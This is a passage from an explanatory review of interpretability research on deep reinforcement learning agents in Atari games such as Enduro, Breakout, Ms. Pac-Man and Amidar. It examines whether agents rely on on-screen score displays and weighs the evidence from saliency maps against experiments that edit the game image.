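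The advantage map has a subtler weakness, because it follows only one A output while the choice of action depends on the differences between them. Suppose a pixel leaves A for steering left at 4 but raises A for steering right from 1 to 5. The map for steering left would be dark at that pixel, even though the pixel changes the chosen action. Conversely, a pixel that raised every A output equally would look bright on the map, but subtracting the mean would cancel its effect. A map of the difference between the A outputs of the two best actions would be a better guide to what affects the agent's steering.

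### Can a score cue in the value stream change the action?

Wang and colleagues observe that "it suffices to evaluate the advantage stream" when choosing an action. So once training has finished, the score has no effect on play if it changes only the state-value estimate, V.

Rosynski and colleagues built a similar two-stream agent, and its gradient maps showed that only the advantage stream had learned properly, while the value stream had strong but chaotic gradients. They traced this to two programming errors, one in how they had linked a layer and one in how they had merged the streams. The faulty agent still scored more than 3,000 points, similar to a related agent of theirs, so they would not have found the errors from the score alone. This isn't a clean test, because the merging error may itself have changed how much the value stream contributed.

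The score can still affect the choice of action through the layers that the streams share. Raileanu and Fergus blamed this same route for bad play in Procgen. Wang and colleagues scaled the combined training signal by 1/√2 where it enters the last convolutional layer, but the value stream still influences which features the network learns.

The digits can also affect the agent's choices through the training targets, because a scoring action changes the digits in the next state and the target includes the network's estimate of that state's value. Suppose a network undervalues any Enduro state by 5 points when the counter of cars still to pass is below 100. The agent has 100 cars left and can overtake one for 1 point. If the next state is truly worth 40 either way, then with γ = 0.99 the target for overtaking is 1 + 0.99 × 35 = 35.65, and the target for staying behind is 0.99 × 40 = 39.6. The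 network would learn to stay behind until further training corrected the error.

A clock is less prone to this problem because it advances whatever the agent does, whereas a score or car counter changes in response to particular actions. The reassuring argument about V therefore applies to a trained network, but only partly to one still in training.

### What Enduro's dashboard shows

Enduro's dashboard contains more than a running total of reward. According to the game's manual (Activision, 1983), it has an odometer, a day indicator and, at the lower right, a counter of cars still to pass. The counter starts at 200 on the first day and 300 on each later day, and falls by one for every car the player overtakes. Green flags appear when the player meets the quota. The game ends if the player hasn't met it by daybreak.

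A human player's score is the final mileage and day. According to the Farama Foundation's *Enduro* page, part of the documentation for the standard Atari software, a learning agent instead gets 1 point for each vehicle it overtakes. The number most closely linked to the agent's reward is therefore the counter, which runs down as the reward accumulates. Wang and colleagues refer only to "the score" and don't specify which dashboard number they mean.

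The distinction matters because the counter gives the agent real information about the task. An agent with 10 cars left to pass shortly before daybreak will probably stay in the game, while one with 150 left will almost certainly be eliminated. The road may look identical, but the first agent can expect much more reward, and an accurate value estimate has to reflect that. The day indicator is also informative, because the other cars drive faster and spread out more each day, which makes them harder to pass.

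Activision's manual explains that the lighting and scenery show how much time is left, as the day passes from dawn into night. The counter doesn't show this, so an accurate estimate of V has to combine the digits on the dashboard with colours elsewhere on the screen. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 500 decisions away is worth less than 1% of an immediate one, so the risk of missing the quota should have little effect on V until the day is nearly over. The printed maps can't test this because they cover only two moments, too few to show whether sensitivity to the counter rises towards daybreak.

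The counter could also help an agent choose actions. In the manual, the game's designer, Larry Miller, advises players to drive only as fast as they need to meet the day's quota, because a car at top speed keeps hitting others. A driver who is well ahead can slow down, while one who is behind late in the night has reason to take risks, like the car in Pardo and colleagues' queue.

A good Enduro player uses the information on the dashboard, so the agent's sensitivity to it is not a sign that the agent learned something wrong, and reward should fall if the whole dashboard is hidden. A more informative test would change the counter from 10 to 150 late in the day, leave the road as it was, and record both V and the chosen action. A drop in V would be correct, and a change in the action would show that the counter affects the policy as well.

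### Breakout's second screen

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks at the top of the screen. Hitting a brick destroys it and earns points, and a player who misses the ball loses a turn. Zahavy and colleagues put the maximum score at 896, which a player reaches by clearing two screens of bricks, each screen worth 448 points.

Zahavy and colleagues describe the second screen as identical to the first except for the score pixels. A network that ignored those pixels should play both screens equally well, but the best agents of the time scored only around 450, roughly the value of one screen. They proposed that networks might over-fit the score pixels, learning to play the screen when the score is low but failing to apply what they learned when the same bricks return with a high score.

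The score is somewhat useful information in Breakout because the supply of bricks is limited. A player has 896 points left to earn at the start of the first screen and 448 at the start of the second, so an undiscounted value estimate should differ between them. But with a discount factor near 0.99, the lack of a third screen makes almost no difference, because that screen would be thousands of steps away. A sensible agent would therefore start both screens with nearly the same value estimate and the same moves.

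### What Zahavy and colleagues compared

The researchers trained a separate deep Q-network on each of the three games. As each network played, they recorded the activity of its last hidden layer in 120,000 game states. They mapped these states using t-SNE, which places states with similar activity near one another in two or three dimensions. They coloured the maps by features such as time, value estimate and remaining oxygen, and looked for groups of states that the network represented similarly. They also made saliency maps from the gradient of the value estimate with respect to the input frames.

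The researchers first checked how the network handled the black frames that fill out the input at the start of a game and the zero target value at its end. On the t-SNE maps, final states gathered in one zone, which the researchers took as a sign that the network handled them correctly. Initial states also formed separate zones, but the researchers report that the network gave them wrong values. They suggested repeating the first real frame in place of the black ones. The finding about initial states gives some support to the concern that a network may associate a black mask with the opening steps of a game.

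Saliency maps from several games showed gradients over the score digits. Zahavy and colleagues took these as support for their claim that the network bases its estimates partly on those pixels. They did not report how strong these gradients were compared with those over the ball, the paddle or the bricks.

The second part came from Seaquest, where the researchers picked out two consecutive states, the first with a three-digit score and the next with a four-digit score. A relatively long arrow joined them on the t-SNE map, and the researchers concluded that the network represents states differently depending on how many digits the score has. Consecutive states were a sensible choice because little else on the screen has time to change.

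But something else usually changes when a player scores. An anonymous reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked how the researchers knew that the jump came from the extra digit and not from a pinkish object that disappeared between the two frames. In Seaquest the score rises when the agent destroys an enemy, so a new digit can easily appear just as an object disappears. Adding the fourth digit to an otherwise unchanged image would have isolated its effect.

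Even if the digit did cause the jump, distance on a t-SNE map doesn't measure error. t-SNE preserves close neighbours much better than long distances. Two states can also differ in the last hidden layer and still lead to the same Q estimates. The Seaquest map also separated states with high and low oxygen, a distinction the agent needs. Separation by score digits shows over-fitting only if it makes the network respond differently to similar situations for no good reason.

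### Whether the score causes the failure

Zahavy and colleagues make a stronger claim about over-fitting in their conclusion than in their discussion of score pixels. In the discussion, they write that an agent "might encounter problems" on the new screen if it over-fits the score, and they propose training an agent that doesn't receive those pixels. In the conclusion, they state that their method discovered over-fitting to specific pixels and recommend cropping these from the input. They also suggest encouraging the network to merge the Seaquest groups that differ only in the number of score digits. They tested none of these remedies, and another ICML reviewer would have preferred to see them put into practice.

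A simpler explanation, consistent with the scores, is that agents often fail to finish the first screen. Wang and colleagues list average Breakout scores for five kinds of deep Q-network, ranging from 345 to 419 points. Any game that reaches the second screen must end with at least 448, so each of these averages must include games that ended on the first. The averages don't show how many games reached the second screen, or how well the agents played there.

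Zahavy and colleagues found a possible reason in their own agent. It first dug a tunnel through the left side of the bricks and bounced the ball along the top, which earned points quickly. But when only a few bricks remained, it kept returning to the same states. The researchers concluded that it was stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to its play would not improve its results. An agent that can't hit the last few bricks will finish a little short of 448 whether or not it can see the score.

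The saliency maps don't show which of these explanations is right, because the gradients came from the value estimate, which a cue can shift without affecting play. To support the over-fitting account, someone would need to show that agents reach the second screen, play it worse than the first, and improve when the digits change. Zahavy and colleagues showed none of this, so their paper supports score over-fitting in Breakout only as a reasonable hypothesis for the failure.

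Breakout would allow an unusually clean test of whether an agent relies on the score display. When the second screen appears, an experimenter could subtract 448 from the displayed score and leave the real score and the rewards unchanged. If the screens differ only in their digits, the altered image would match one the network often received in training, without the unfamiliar black patch that a mask adds. An agent that failed when shown the true score but played normally when shown the reduced one would be relying on the digits. If it failed both times, some other difference between the screens would have to be the cause.

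## Planted hints and Ms. Pac-Man: blurring parts of the screen

A gradient map shows how a network responds to a tiny change in one pixel. Greydanus and colleagues instead blurred a small patch of the game image and measured how much the network's output changed. They tested the method on agents trained with a planted cue, so they knew in advance which part of the image the maps should highlight. Another group later used the method on Ms. Pac-Man and found an agent whose value estimate was sensitive to the score.

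### Making a blur map

The agents learned with A3C, an actor-critic method that trains on many copies of a game at once. A single network produced both the policy and the value estimate. It contained an LSTM, a memory component that carries information over from earlier frames, so it needed only one new 80-by-80-pixel greyscale frame at each step.

Mapping one frame takes five steps:

1. Make a blurred copy A of the frame I, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.
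2. Pick a point (i, j) and blend the blurred copy into the original around that point.
3. Run the network on the altered frame, leaving its memory of earlier frames as it was.
4. Record half the squared change in the output.
5. Move 5 pixels along and repeat until the grid covers the frame.

The blend in step 2 is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a bell-shaped mask centred on (i, j), with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Compared with its strength at the centre, the blur has 61% of the weight 5 pixels away and 14% of it 10 pixels away.

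The policy and the value estimate each get their own map:

S_policy(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

S_value(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π stands for the logits, the raw numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. If blurring a patch lowers the value estimate from 20 to 18, that patch scores 2 on the value map. An 80 by 80 frame has 256 grid points, so each frame needs 257 runs of the network, including one on the original image.

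Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities, but logits can change without affecting the policy. If a blur raised the logits of all three actions by 1, the patch would score 1.5 on the policy map, even though the action probabilities would stay the same.

The published images show the policy map in blue and the value map in red, on different scales. The notebook that Greydanus and colleagues released for Breakout brightens the policy map by a factor of 200 and the value map by a factor of 100. A patch that looks more red than blue therefore doesn't necessarily matter more to the value estimate than to the policy.

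### What a blur can miss

Greydanus and colleagues chose to blur patches of the screen rather than cover them with a solid colour, because a solid patch adds new edges and colours. A blur changes the image less, but this can make it a weak test of whether an agent relies on a display.

Some displays stay legible after blurring. A fuel bar 30 pixels long is still about 30 pixels long after a blur of this size, though its ends are slightly softer. Blurring also spreads light without removing much of it, so it would hardly affect a network that estimates the number of lives from the total brightness of a row of icons. Part of a long score can also stay legible, because the method blurs one patch at a time. Six digits, each 8 pixels wide on the original screen, span 24 pixels at half size, and a blur centred on one end leaves the other end untouched.

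Blurring does destroy very small digits, since a solid bright block 3 pixels square keeps only about 15% of its brightness at the centre. But it leaves a grey smudge instead of a different number, and the map records the network's response to the smudge. Suppose a game has ten points to win, and a network estimates value as 10 minus the digit on the screen and treats a smudge as a 5. When the score is 9, blurring the digit moves the estimate from 1 to 5, for a map score of 8. When the score is 5, blurring changes nothing and the map is dark there, even though the estimate depends entirely on the digit. Maps from many frames with different game scores would reveal the dependence, but a single frame might not.

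Memory can also hide an agent's reliance on a display. The method blurs only the current frame, and a score often stays the same for many frames, so an agent with an LSTM may still have the score in memory. The Pong maps suggest this matters. As the ball approached, the policy map lit up over the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball's movements are fully predictable, so the agent needs little new information about the ball from each frame. A score is even easier to predict during a rally. To test an agent with memory, an experimenter would have to blur the display in every frame from the start of the game.

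A saliency map can only highlight parts of the screen that the network receives. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an xaitk-saliency tutorial that reruns the Breakout agent, keeps only rows 35 to 195 of the original 210. Breakout shows its score above row 35, so the tutorial's maps could not have highlighted it. They highlight the ball, the area above the paddle and, for the value estimate, holes in the bricks. The maps therefore have no bearing on the suggestion by Zahavy and colleagues that Breakout agents over-fit to the score.

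Huber and colleagues found a more general weakness when they tested the method on deep Q-networks in four games. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal when those weights are replaced. With a random output layer, the blur maps changed less than maps from a similar method that covers patches of the screen instead of blurring them. A bright patch still means that blurring that area changed the network's output. But the overall pattern may depend more on how strongly each object affects the earlier layers than on how the output layer has learned to use that information.

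### Planting a cue on the screen

Greydanus and colleagues built agents that play well for the wrong reasons to test whether their maps could expose them. In Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, they encoded the action that a strong, already trained "expert" agent considered most probable in a row of pixels at the top of each frame. Each possible action had its own position in the row, and they lit the one for the expert's action. In his own account, Greydanus (2017) describes these "hint pixels" as green and places them at the top of the game space, so the crop did not remove them.

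One set of agents learned to predict the expert's choices with true hints on the screen. A control set learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels, so those agents had to use the ball, the paddle and other objects. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when every agent earned at least as much reward as the human baseline. The researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play.

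The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. Maps of the agents with true hints highlighted the hint pixels, while maps of the control agents highlighted objects in the game. Both sets of agents had pixels in the same place, but only the agents that could learn something from those pixels responded strongly to the blurring. This rules out the objection that blurring that strip might disturb any network.

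The researchers also showed Breakout videos to 31 students and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. Without the maps, 15 students chose the agent that copied the hints and 11 chose the control agent. With the maps, 8 chose the agent that copied the hints and 18 chose the control. In each case, five couldn't tell.

This is good evidence that a blur map can find a cue that dominates an agent's decisions. The hint was as strong a cue as possible because it showed the answer the agent had to predict. The controller overlays that Magne and colleagues masked in their gameplay videos also showed the answer.

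The experiment doesn't show that the method would find a weaker cue. Because the formula squares the change in output, a cue that moves the logits a tenth as far as the ball does is a hundredth as bright, and a viewer could easily miss it. Greydanus and colleagues could have tested this by making the hints correct only some of the time and checking whether the bright area faded as the hints became less useful. They compared the maps by eye and reported no measure of the difference.

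The test's agents also learned policies by imitating an expert's actions, not by predicting future reward. The test therefore doesn't directly support value maps, although the method's main finding about a score comes from one.

### An agent with an attention bottleneck

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) reported that finding in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. They wanted an agent whose design would show which parts of the screen it was using, so they forced all visual information through a bottleneck.

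The agent receives the whole Atari frame in colour, including any score. Convolutional layers with their own memory turn the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each covering roughly 8 by 8 pixels. Each cell has two lists of numbers: a key, which determines how well the cell matches a search, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. (This "value" is unrelated to the value function.) Both lists also include 64 fixed numbers that encode the cell's position.

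A separate LSTM, which goes on to choose the action, produces four search vectors called queries from its state at the previous step. Each query q gives every cell c a weight and then collects a weighted sum:

weight(c) = exp(q · key(c)) / Σ exp(q · key(c′))

answer = Σ weight(c) × value(c)

Both sums run over all 540 cells. The weights for a query add up to 1, so more weight on the score leaves less for everything else. The agent produces its policy and value estimate from the four answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward.

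Drawing the weights over the screen gives an attention map. To check that cells with small weights contributed little, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero. Performance in Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders did not get worse.

Across the Atari games, attention usually fell on the player, enemies, power-ups and the score. In a sequence of ten Enduro frames, one of the four queries mostly tracked the player's car and the score. Mott and colleagues attribute the attention on the score to its importance for the value function. But all four answers feed both outputs, so an attention map alone can't show which output uses the digits. To find out, they blurred parts of the screen.

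### Where the Ms. Pac-Man agent used the score

Mott and colleagues made blur maps for the attention agent and for a baseline agent, a deep convolutional network without the bottleneck. The game was Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. To reach a suitable position, they let each trained agent play for more than 200 unaltered frames, then blurred the final frame at one point after another. The printed comparison uses one frame per agent, but the researchers also posted videos online.

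Their summary lists the baseline's sensitivities together, as the area immediately in front of the player and the score. The separate maps show that these belong to different outputs:

| Agent | Policy map | Value map |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Area around Ms. Pac-Man | Mostly the score |
| Attention agent | Area around Ms. Pac-Man, more sharply focused along its coming path | Longer paths through the maze |

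The baseline's sensitivity to the score was therefore in its value map. Its policy map was similar to the attention agent's, as one would expect if the score helps to predict reward but not to choose a direction. The Enduro maps from Wang and colleagues showed the same difference between value and policy, though they came from a different method and a different kind of network.

The comparison may understate the policy's sensitivity. Mott and colleagues measured changes in action probabilities, whereas Greydanus and colleagues used logits. Probabilities barely change when an agent is almost certain of its choice, and a patch can never score more than 1 on a map of these changes, even if the blur makes the agent switch from complete certainty about one action to complete certainty about another. The value map has no such limit. The policy could therefore have a weak response to the on-screen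 score that is hard to see on its map.

The attention bottleneck may not explain why the second agent looked at the maze instead of the score, because the agents also differed in other ways that affect how useful a score display is. The attention agent had a memory and received the previous reward as an input, so it could keep a rough count of its progress without reading any digits. The baseline had neither, so the score was one of the few things on its screen that summed up the game so far. A fairer comparison would have used Mott and colleagues' other baseline, which had an LSTM and also received the previous reward. However, that agent played Ms. Pac-Man poorly, with a human-normalised score of 6.4%, against 195.9% for the baseline they used and 442.8% for the attention agent.

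The value map can't show whether the baseline was using the score sensibly. A higher score tends to mean that fewer dots remain, but the dots are also on the screen and show this more directly. Ghosts are worth far more points than dots, which makes the score an even less reliable guide to how many dots remain. An agent that estimates value from the score could therefore misjudge it after eating unusually many ghosts, when the score is high and many dots are left.

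Mott and colleagues could have tested this with a method they used in Seaquest, where they pasted a picture of a fish into the agent's input without adding a fish to the game. The attention agent turned towards the picture and fired, and when it didn't disappear, turned back and fired again. Pasting a different score into Ms. Pac-Man would have shown whether the number affected the baseline's value estimate, its movements or both. They report no such test, so the evidence of reliance on the score is limited to the value estimate in one published frame.

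### Separate masks for the policy and the value estimate

If the policy and the value estimate use different parts of the screen, an agent could have a separate attention map for each. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one. Their network extracts features from an 80 by 80 grey image and passes them to a policy branch and a value branch. Each branch computes its own mask M, with a number between 0 and 1 for every location, and multiplies its features by it:

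F′ = F × M

These numbers don't have to add up to 1, unlike the weights in Mott and colleagues' agent. A branch can give full weight to the score without reducing the weight on the ghosts, so a bright area on one of these masks is weaker evidence that the network needs that part of the screen.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy mask covered the area around the player and, at one point, the dots it was about to eat. The value mask covered the whole screen at the start and shrank as the dots disappeared, while the value estimate fell. In Space Invaders, the value mask also shrank as the player destroyed the invaders. In both games, the value branch seems to have used the objects themselves to track the points still available, which a score shows only indirectly.

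Itaya and colleagues never mention either mask falling on a score or a life counter. The only gauge they discuss is Seaquest's oxygen bar. This is weak evidence that the agents ignored the other displays, because the paper describes selected frames and doesn't measure how much of each mask lay over a given region. A value mask that covers the entire screen would also include any score shown on it.

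To check that the policy mask affected play, they inverted it in the trained agent, replacing M with 1 − M. This suppresses the areas the mask had emphasised and emphasises those it had suppressed. The table gives the agent's average scores over 100 games with each mask, using the best of five training runs, alongside scores for random play.

| Game | Normal mask | Inverted policy mask | Random actions |
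|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 |
| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 |

Itaya and colleagues calculated that the average fell by more than 90% in every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent did worse than random play.

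The collapse shows that the policy depends heavily on its mask, but not which objects it relies on, because inversion changes the whole image at once. A mask value of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and a value of 0.1 becomes 0.9, so features that the later layers had always received faintly arrive nine times as strong. Some of the damage may come from that unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of useful information, as with a black patch added only at test time. If the policy mask had been suppressing the score, inverting it would have made the digits more prominent.

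Itaya and colleagues inverted only the policy mask. The value mask acts after the policy and value branches split, so inverting it in a trained agent would leave play unchanged. To test whether the value branch uses a score, an experimenter would have to set its mask to zero over the digits and record the value estimate.

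## Amidar: changing the displayed score during play

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score while an agent was playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. This tests how the agent responds to a different number, whereas blurring the score only tests how it responds to a smudge. The agent's reward changed, while the saliency maps stayed much the same. The experiment is direct evidence that a displayed score can affect how an agent plays, but it does not show what the agent used the score for.

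### What researchers had claimed from saliency maps

The experiment grew out of the survey that found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. All 46 treated a bright area as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Of the 46 claims, 21 relied on gradient maps, 11 on blur maps, 9 on attention maps and 5 on object saliency maps (described below).

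At least eight of the 46 claims concern a score, a counter or a gauge. In three of these, Zahavy and colleagues suggest that Breakout agents over-fit the score, Mott and colleagues compare two Ms. Pac-Man agents, and Zhao Yang and colleagues interpret the attention of an Enduro agent. The Enduro agent had two attention areas, one of which moved from the cars to the dashboard when only 13 cars were left to pass. The researchers wrote that the agent was celebrating in advance. It is hard to think of an experiment that could falsify this, and Atrey and colleagues name unfalsifiable claims as one of their main complaints about the literature.

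Three claims in the survey had further experimental support, and only one of them was among the eight. In that case, Christian Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. They ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. The other two claims were about objects in the playing area, and the researchers tested them by editing the image. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, they added a pellet next to the agent's usual path, and the agent went past without eating it.

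Atrey and colleagues recommend splitting each claim into three parts: which objects are bright on the saliency map, what the agent has learned about them, and how it behaves as a result. An experimenter can then change the objects and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

### Three kinds of intervention

How much such a test can show depends on what the experimenter changes. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by how they affect the pixels, the game state (the variables the program uses to draw each picture, such as positions and the score) and the concept under study.

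| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring a symmetrical scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

Blurring or blanking the score distorts the picture, because the game still holds a score, such as 150, that the screen no longer shows. If the experimenter instead changes the score in the game state, the program draws the new digits in the usual place, font and colour. However, a score of 3,000 beside an untouched maze would still be unfamiliar to the agent.

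Experimenters can use a semantics-preserving change to test a claim that should hold wherever an object is. A popular claim about Breakout is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and a saliency map of one frame was bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, and in another version the ball and paddle as well. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not.

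In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that changes more than the experimenter intended. Whether a change is fat-hand depends on the question being studied. Rewriting Amidar's score leaves the maze, the player and the enemies unchanged, so it suits a question about how the agent navigates. But an agent's reward is normally the change in its score, so resetting 150 to 0 could register as a loss of 150 points unless the experimenter counts reward separately. The paper does not explain how the researchers handled this.

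### Toybox and object saliency

The original Atari games have no convenient way to edit the score, so Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rebuilt games. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders written in the programming language Rust. An experimenter can pause a game, export its state, edit any part of it and resume play.

The Toybox games are imitations, because the original source code is not available. Tosch and colleagues checked how close they were by training ten agents with each of three algorithms on the original and rebuilt versions of each game, then testing every agent over 30 games. In Amidar, the agents' scores and rankings were similar in the two versions. A result from Toybox is therefore likely to hold for the original game, although small differences in how the digits look could matter in a test of the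 score display.

Atrey and colleagues made gradient maps, blur maps and object saliency maps of the same altered games. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, introduced object saliency. Their software finds each object by sliding a small picture of it across the screen until it matches. It then paints over the object in the background colour and measures

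w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where s is the original image and sₒ is the image without the object. If removing a cherry lowers the Q estimate from 12 to 9, the cherry has a saliency of 3. A negative number means that the estimate rises when the object disappears, as it might for a ghost. The agent in the Amidar experiment did not estimate Q, so its maps had to use the network's raw outputs instead.

Iyer and colleagues wanted maps that people could understand, and a map of whole objects is easier to read than one of scattered pixels. But 40 participants who watched a Ms. Pac-Man video and then judged whether a set of maps belonged to it were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

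When applied to a score, object saliency effectively masks the digits for a single frame at test time. It tests the effect of removing the displayed number, but not of changing it to a different number.

### Four false scores

In Amidar, the player has to travel along every passage of a grid while avoiding enemies. The game is deterministic, and Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching it that the enemies follow fixed loops.

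Atrey and colleagues trained an agent for 40 million steps with A2C, an actor-critic method, using the default settings of a standard implementation. The agent's saliency maps were almost always bright over the player. Surprisingly, they were often just as bright over the score throughout the game.

The researchers considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with higher reward. Or, because the game unfolds the same way each time, it might have learned a lookup table linking each score to an action. For example, if the agent always has 87 points when it reaches a certain junction, it could learn to turn left when the score is 87. The researchers combined these explanations into the hypothesis that the agent uses the score to navigate the board and so follows similar paths in each game.

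They tested it by changing the score in four ways:

| Intervention | Displayed score |
|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | Changes to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | Stays at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game |
| Countdown | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step |

For each version, they averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of a game. At each step they recorded the total reward so far and the average saliency in a 25-by-15-pixel box over the score. If the agent died early, they carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps.

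### Reward changed, but the maps did not

All four interventions changed the total reward, typically because the agent died early. Performance was worst when the displayed score changed erratically, as it did with the resets and the random numbers. The fixed score and the countdown harmed performance less. The paper plots the rewards as curves but gives no totals or figures for the losses.

Because reward changed, the score must have affected the agent's policy and not only its value estimate. The experiment therefore shows more than the Ms. Pac-Man blur maps, in which only the value estimate responded clearly to the score.

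The saliency of the score followed nearly the same pattern over time as in the unaltered game. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency does not determine behaviour, because similar maps accompanied very different results. Blur and gradient maps showed similar patterns.

Object saliency measures how much a network's output changes when an object is erased, which may explain part of this. Suppose the output is 5 when the display shows 20, 6 when it shows 150, and 3 when there are no digits. Erasing the digits changes the output by 2 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the score appears bright on both saliency maps. The difference between 5 and 6 could still make the agent take another passage.

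The researchers also measured the correlation between changes in reward and changes in saliency over time. For object saliency, the correlations ranged from 0.041 for the fixed score to 0.274 for the resets. The text of the paper describes all but one of the four as statistically insignificant, but in the appendix table only the fixed score's correlation is insignificant, with a p-value of 0.20. The other three have p-values below 0.001.

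However, the correlations are weak, and even the largest accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The p-values also need caution. They match what a standard test would give for 1,000 independent measurements, but successive moments in a game are far from independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

The three kinds of map also gave different results. For the fixed score, the correlation was 0.286 with gradient maps, 0.041 with object saliency and −0.02 with blur maps. An experimenter who used only one method could have formed a different impression of how saliency and reward were related, depending on the method.

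Two features of the calculation make the correlations hard to interpret. When an agent dies early, its recorded saliency drops to zero just as its reward stops growing, which can create a correlation unrelated to how the network processes the score. The reward is also a running total. If a false score causes a wrong turn at step 100 and the agent dies at step 300, most of the lost reward appears long after the network's response mattered. The similarity of the saliency curves is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion than the correlations.

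### Was the score a guide to the route?

Holding the displayed score constant and making it count down did less damage than the other interventions, which fits poorly with the idea that the agent uses the score to look up its next move. Such an agent would find the same entry at every step if the score never changed, and should soon go wrong. A countdown should be even worse, because almost every number shown would be wrong for that point in the game.

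The countdown is less uniform over the 1,000 steps than it appears. If the size of the drop varies from step to step, the average drop is 10.5 points, and the display would reach zero after about 286 steps. The paper does not specify what the display showed after that.

Sudden changes in the digits are another possible explanation. The agent's network follows the design of the 2015 deep Q-network, which receives four frames at a time. When the score jumps from 150 to 0, the next three inputs contain both numbers, a combination the agent would rarely or never have seen in training. With a jump every 12.5 steps on average, this would affect about a quarter of the inputs. A fixed score never produces these mixed inputs, which is consistent with its milder effect.

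The countdown is evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, because it changes the digits at every step and so puts four different numbers into nearly every input. The explanation can hold only if the size of the change matters. The countdown makes small changes. A drop from 2,480 to 2,470 alters one digit, whereas a reset from 150 to 0 removes two.

A third possibility, which fits all four results, is that the score influences which of several workable routes the agent takes without determining each move. Suppose the agent tends to go left at a junction when the score is low and right when it is high. With a fixed score it would keep preferring the same direction, and with a countdown its preference would change only gradually. With random scores it might set off left, turn back a few steps later and run into an enemy.

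An experimenter could tell the last two explanations apart by rewriting the score in all four frames at once. The number would still jump every 5 to 20 steps, but no input would contain two different scores. If the agent still died early, mixed scores within an input could not be the cause.

Whichever explanation is right, a small change in behaviour can cause a large loss of reward in Amidar. Tosch and colleagues replaced the enemies' fixed loops with other movement patterns and started the enemies close to the player. An A2C agent that could not use the game's jump button then died quickly under every pattern except the one it had trained on. They concluded that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid enemies. Such an agent depends on timing, so a few hesitations caused by an unfamiliar score could put it in an enemy's way.

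The agent's repeated routes could also have an explanation that does not involve the score. The screen shows the player's position, the enemies' positions and the passages already covered, each of which indicates how far the game has progressed. An agent could learn a fixed route from these cues and still be disrupted when the displayed score changes in unusual ways.

The experiment did not test a similar change elsewhere on the screen, so the early deaths could reflect sensitivity to flicker in general rather than reliance on the score. The results also come from one game and one training set-up, a choice Atrey and colleagues call arbitrary because they were interested in methods of explanation. The results do not show how an agent trained with the score hidden would play.

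### Later changes to Amidar and Pong

Later work on Amidar shows why changes to the score need to be compared with other changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on Atari games. HackAtari edits the console's memory while the game is running, so the original program draws the altered scene. The Amidar variations change the characters or give the player unlimited lives, but do not change the score.

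The researchers trained agents on the ordinary game and tested them on the variations without further training. Replacing the player's figure with a paint roller cut a PPO agent's average score from 1,052 to 271 and a deep Q-network's from 867 to 71. Human players improved from 115 to 360, although they had also had more practice by then.

Not every visual change was harmful. Turning the enemies into pigs raised the PPO agent's score to 1,313 but lowered the deep Q-network's to 480. An agent's reaction to one visual change is therefore a poor guide to how it, or another agent, will react to a different one. If altering the score display causes a large loss of reward, the loss could partly reflect the agent's general fragility to visual changes.

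The same technique could bring the false-score test to the original Amidar. The experimenter would again have to keep the true reward separate.

Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, altered the displayed scores in a version of Pong with two balls. The agent earned a point by getting the first ball past its opponent or by hitting the second, and lost a point for missing either. The researchers trained 50 A2C agents on this game, and saliency measurements showed more attention to the scores than in two simpler versions. They treated this as a reason to run an experiment, which is how Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps.

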